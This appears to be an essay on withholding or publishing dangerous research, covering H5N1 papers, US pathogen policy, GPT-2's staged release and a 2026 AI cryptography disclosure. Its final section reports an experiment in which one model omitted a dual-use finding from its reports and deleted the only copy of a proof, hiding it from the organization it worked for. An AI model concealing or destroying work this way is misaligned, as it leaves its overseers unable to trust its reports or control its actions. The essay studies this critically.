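H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin ran the ferret experiments, both with NIH funding. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research* notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse.

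At its December 2011 meeting the NSABB voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It wanted the journals to report that H5N1 could adapt to mammals but to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues began their pause on such experiments. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

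The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. They also thought the results could improve surveillance, and that American redactions might damage international cooperation on flu. The minority believed Fouchier's virus might be as pathogenic as the original, and that existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of the findings.

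The reversal also had a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board called for managed access, in which only vetted applicants receive sensitive details. A team publishing on AI-designed proteins tried such an arrangement in 2025.

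The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier had first needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which, unlike the NSABB, could legally have stopped him. The reviews and revisions had delayed publication by several months, but the journals published both papers without the redactions the board had first requested.

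### From review to a funding ban

American officials now began reviewing work before they funded it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the changes. From March 2012 agencies had to review proposals that involved at least one of 15 dangerous agents and at least one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. A 2013 framework for H5N1 also required that the altered virus could plausibly arise in nature. If it could not, a laboratory escape would be the only likely cause of an outbreak, and studying the virus would do little to prepare for one.

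In 2014 federal laboratories reported several safety failures, including shipments of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but they reopened the argument. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. On 17 October the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

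The Department of Health and Human Services lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. Reviewers now considered the pathogen that an experiment was likely to produce, whatever organism it started from. They assessed only four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

Those numbers could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to need review, or that the system missed most of it. Epstein points to a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. He argues that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research escaped review. The term "gain-of-function" caused further confusion. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded such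 research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that met the government's threshold for special review.

The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about the Wuhan research prompted the White House to issue broader rules in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that people on both sides of the dispute largely welcomed the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of government policy, gave them an A minus but was disappointed that officials would not publish details of the research they reviewed. Epstein objected that the rules no longer required an altered pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic.

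The rules did not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines had passed without one. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat.

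The new policy, issued on 20 July 2026, bars agencies from funding experiments that have any of seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). Six of the Fink committee's seven classes reappear among those outcomes. The committee wanted scientists to review such work, whereas the government now refuses to fund it when it could do serious harm. The list also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A single independent body must review any experiment that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. The ban does not generally extend to purely computational research, and the government only suggests that journals review sensitive manuscripts more strictly.

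These rules were still not fully in force in the autumn of 2026. One part of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until mid-November, and another gave them 180, until January 2027. In September, NIH stated on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that research flagged under the 2025 order would remain paused until the agency had its own requirements. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions were so broad that they would weaken the response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Lipsitch told a reporter that the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

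### Two readings of the record

The H5N1 review came too late, as its critics argue. The researchers had done the experiments and written the papers before the board saw them, and the board itself wrote that scientists should identify such problems early. Critics also argue that the board gave way, but this is less clear. New data and revised manuscripts gave its members reasons to change their minds, though they also had no workable way to redact the papers.

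Others think the dispute forced a debate that biology needed without suppressing useful science. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, valued the discussion but found that it had produced no consensus on oversight. Both flu papers were published, and governments wrote rules that had been stalled for years. But this defence applies better to the review of the papers than to the funding pauses of 2014 and 2025, which stopped research outright. The 2025 pause included tuberculosis projects that had little to do with pandemics.

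### An early application to AI

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used Fouchier's case to think about AI that works with language. They examined a leading conference's paper on predicting prison terms from Chinese court records. They acknowledged that algorithms were unlikely to spread like a virus or to kill, but thought computer scientists faced the same question of who should decide what to publish. The conference's call for papers had given reviewers no ethical grounds for a decision. They doubted that the field's professional association should be an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to be one. They raised the possibility of requiring a structured risk assessment with every release of code or a model.

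Leins and colleagues' comparison with H5N1 fits their own example poorly, because people feared that somebody would misuse Fouchier's results, whereas Leins and colleagues were mainly worried about the sentencing model's intended use, advising judges. The conference's 2020 rules covered both kinds of worry. Under them, the conference asked authors to discuss ethical issues in their papers, and the organizers could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

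## Does the comparison hold? Theory, reviews and AI release decisions

Publishing a dangerous result informs both attackers and defenders, whether the result concerns graphite, bird flu or software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, sets out what determines which side gains more. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or the ordinary benefits of open science, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

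### What makes a publication dangerous

The first factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether people would acquire the knowledge without publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker, because a government may employ scientists who could produce the result unaided, but most swindlers could not. The factor also applies to defenders, since a large technology company might well have found the weakness itself, and a warning adds little when a technology has only one obvious misuse.

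The second factor is whether people can apply what they read. Attackers have to notice the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Which people benefit depends on what the author releases. An original insight helps experts, who can write their own code. Code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

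The third factor is whether a good defence exists. Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country improve its defences, such as bunkers.

The fourth factor is how hard it is to get a defence to the people who need it. Software companies can send out updates over the internet. But when the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was for owners to give up master keys, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a fix.

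The table applies the four factors to four cases. An asterisk marks an editorial judgement. The other entries follow Shevlane and Dafoe or, for the defence against a cryptographic weakness, the companies that found it.

| Case | Would attackers get it anyway? | Could they apply it? | Is there a defence? | Could the defence spread cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite result, 1940 | Mostly: German scientists had a similar figure* | Not without cleaner coke* | None adequate against a bomb | There was none to spread* |
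| H5N1 papers, 2012 | Few could do the work themselves* | Only with a skilled laboratory* | Partial: vaccines and surveillance* | No: vaccines must reach whole populations* |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Some states perhaps, many others not | Easily, once they had the trained model | Partial: attackers can evade detectors | Not where people must change their habits |
| Cryptographic weakness, 2026 | Probably in time: two companies found weaknesses separately* | Hard to judge while the methods are secret* | Yes: newer encryption standards | No: a great many systems must switch* |

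Delay helps most in the last case, because a defence exists and more systems can adopt it with each month of secrecy. In 1940 secrecy could only keep the Allies ahead in a race. But the framework shows only which facts matter, and people can still disagree about those facts, as members of the American board did over Fouchier's H5N1 paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than code. By 2020, for example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognizing one another by voice. This reason applies less widely now, because AI also finds weaknesses in the mathematics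 behind encryption, and engineers can replace a weak encryption method.

### "Someone else would publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should leave this out of the decision and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten will publish a result that each might have preferred to keep unpublished.

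Their reply is weaker when others won't follow the rule. After Joliot-Curie's group published in 1939, American physicists would have hidden little by withholding the same finding. The rule worked better in 1940, when Breit's committee could reach American authors through the journals. So an author has good reason to propose a common rule and to follow it while others do, but much less reason to keep withholding a result that is already in print.

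The argument also tends to confuse researchers with attackers. Researchers can change their field's norms, which help determine whether another researcher publishes. Those norms don't affect whether a hostile government discovers the result for itself, a possibility that Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) accept that another group may well release a technology if enough people want it, but argue that a delay can still make a substantial difference if it gives defenders time to prepare. The likelihood that someone else would publish is therefore a good excuse for publishing only if they would do so too soon for anyone to use the delay.

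### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear field, engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

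Most of the 43 deal with international security, institutions or safety regulation rather than publication. Those about the early nuclear years come closest to research ethics, and their assessments of secrecy are mixed. Ord argues from Soviet spying that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind, so AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied postwar proposals for international control, argue that secrecy can damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

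Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful even when the two fields are not closely alike. Writers can draw on it for a vocabulary to describe strategic problems, learn from what has failed before, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some writers take this as a warning against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Hatz adds that it is also valuable to learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

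This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it would justify any comparison, since we can learn from both similarities and differences. That kind of usefulness cannot show that AI researchers should do what physicists did. The selection also favours the analogy, since it would have excluded a short article that rejected the analogy without studying a nuclear case.

Hatz does cite such critics separately. They object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private organizations do much of the research. Critics raised most of these objections against proposals for treaties and inspectors, but two also matter for publication. The Fink committee listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, but nobody could write such a short list for a model that writes, programs and does mathematics. And because private companies pay for much of AI research,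 no funder can impose rules on the whole field as the NIH largely could in biology.

The most serious objection to applying the nuclear comparison to publication decisions comes from two writers in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted by Gibbons, who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons still finds the analogy helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide which models to release.

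The objection is right about models, because someone who downloads a model has a working system, while a reader of Fermi's paper would still have needed uranium, clean graphite and a factory. It applies much less to an AI paper that only describes a method, because the reader still has to build the system. The physicists' experience is therefore a better guide to publishing papers than to releasing models.

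### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a small version but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. Larger versions followed in a staged release, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where companies can patch flaws in their software, but no patch could stop fake text from fooling readers.

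In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that withholding the model was therefore futile. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan also criticized the length of the delay, saying that security researchers often wait only about a month. The replication is good evidence that other capable researchers could soon build the model, but weaker evidence that attackers could, because many people who might want fake reviews could not have trained it themselves. Once the students published their copy, those people no longer needed to train one.

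Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI for delaying the release of its model, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they did carry dangers, but that this was a reason to release them openly, because researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to study the threat. Zellers argued that attackers would easily build their own and that defenders needed to know what to expect. Even so, his team at first sent the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email, and released them openly several months later. In practice, this was fairly close to what OpenAI did. Grover could help detect fake articles, but when the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that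 got through were harder to catch.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. As with recombinant DNA, this could mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was never large. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that one critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that OpenAI's decision was either futile or a media strategy to create hype.

### Managed access for a protein-design paper

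In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on AI-designed proteins that could get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They made their main findings public but put the more sensitive data and code under managed access. Researchers who want this material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which checks who they are and how they plan to use it. The material is tiered by hazard, and successful applicants must sign agreements on its use. The restriction has no fixed end date, but material can be released later, and another organization can take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

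The team took its approach to the flaw from computer security, but it faced the same publication problem as the American board had with H5N1. This time IBBIS agreed to vet readers, which no agency had been willing to do in 2012. The arrangement shows that a leading journal will accept a paper when readers must apply to see part of the evidence. It is weaker evidence on whether vetting stops attackers, who could run openly available design tools themselves.

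### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they might. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards.

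The companies appealed to practice in cryptography, not to physics or biology. Cryptographers trust a system once it has survived repeated attempts to break it, so the companies called testing for weaknesses early "best practice". This explains why they looked for weaknesses, but not why they kept the methods secret. A better reason for secrecy is that a defence exists but takes time to install. The defence is a newer set of standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems to these standards until the first half of 2027.

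Anthropic had just handled another discovery differently. In November it privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, and published them at the end of the month. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a review group of cryptographers found no practical break in the standards in use. The proposed attack needed more computation than known attacks. Publishing the result therefore gave attackers nothing they could use yet, which may not be true of the withheld methods.

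Secrecy also caused problems. Johnson describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, which spread because nobody had given details. Knodel notes that even the announcement of the review group prompted speculation. During the Second World War, the gap in American physics journals helped alert the Soviet Union to American work on a bomb. In 2026 the companies publicly confirmed that the weaknesses exist and that AI can help find them, so rivals know the search is worthwhile. But the companies could hardly have kept quiet, because few organizations would hurry to replace their encryption without a reason.

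The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. She argues against limits on research, but supports caution about disclosure when people need time to protect systems already in use. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

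The separate discoveries at two companies are some evidence for her view. But both companies were using unreleased models. An adversary with weaker models might need months longer, and that delay would matter while organizations are still switching standards. The risk of theft is also a problem for her argument, because continued research could give an adversary a discovery it would not have made alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work.

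Axios also reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this research. Mowshowitz wrote on 7 December that Reuters had confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused it. This is closer to the biologists' moratorium of 1974 than to the physicists' withheld papers, except that the government asked for it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, opposes restrictions that the National Security Agency was reportedly considering, arguing that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. If a laboratory outside the pause soon finds the same weaknesses, that will strengthen the case that pausing achieves little.

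### When the researcher is an AI

Kezin and colleagues introduced their November 2026 experiment on AI research agents with the example of Szilard's secret patent. They told each of four models that it had verified a discovery no human could find in a lifetime, and that its only message would be a progress report, which might leak. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. Five of the eight main findings in each field were dual-use, but the prompts never said that any finding was dangerous. GPT-5.6 usually left the dangerous finding out of its reports, and in one mathematics trial it deleted the only copy of a proof about factoring numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption. The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and always reported the deletion when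 they did. The scenario was invented, so the experiment is weak evidence of what agents would do in a real laboratory. The scenario also favoured silence, because it ruled out another human soon making the discovery and warned the models about leaks. Szilard wanted to keep his work from hostile governments, whereas GPT-5.6 hid the finding from the organization it was working for.
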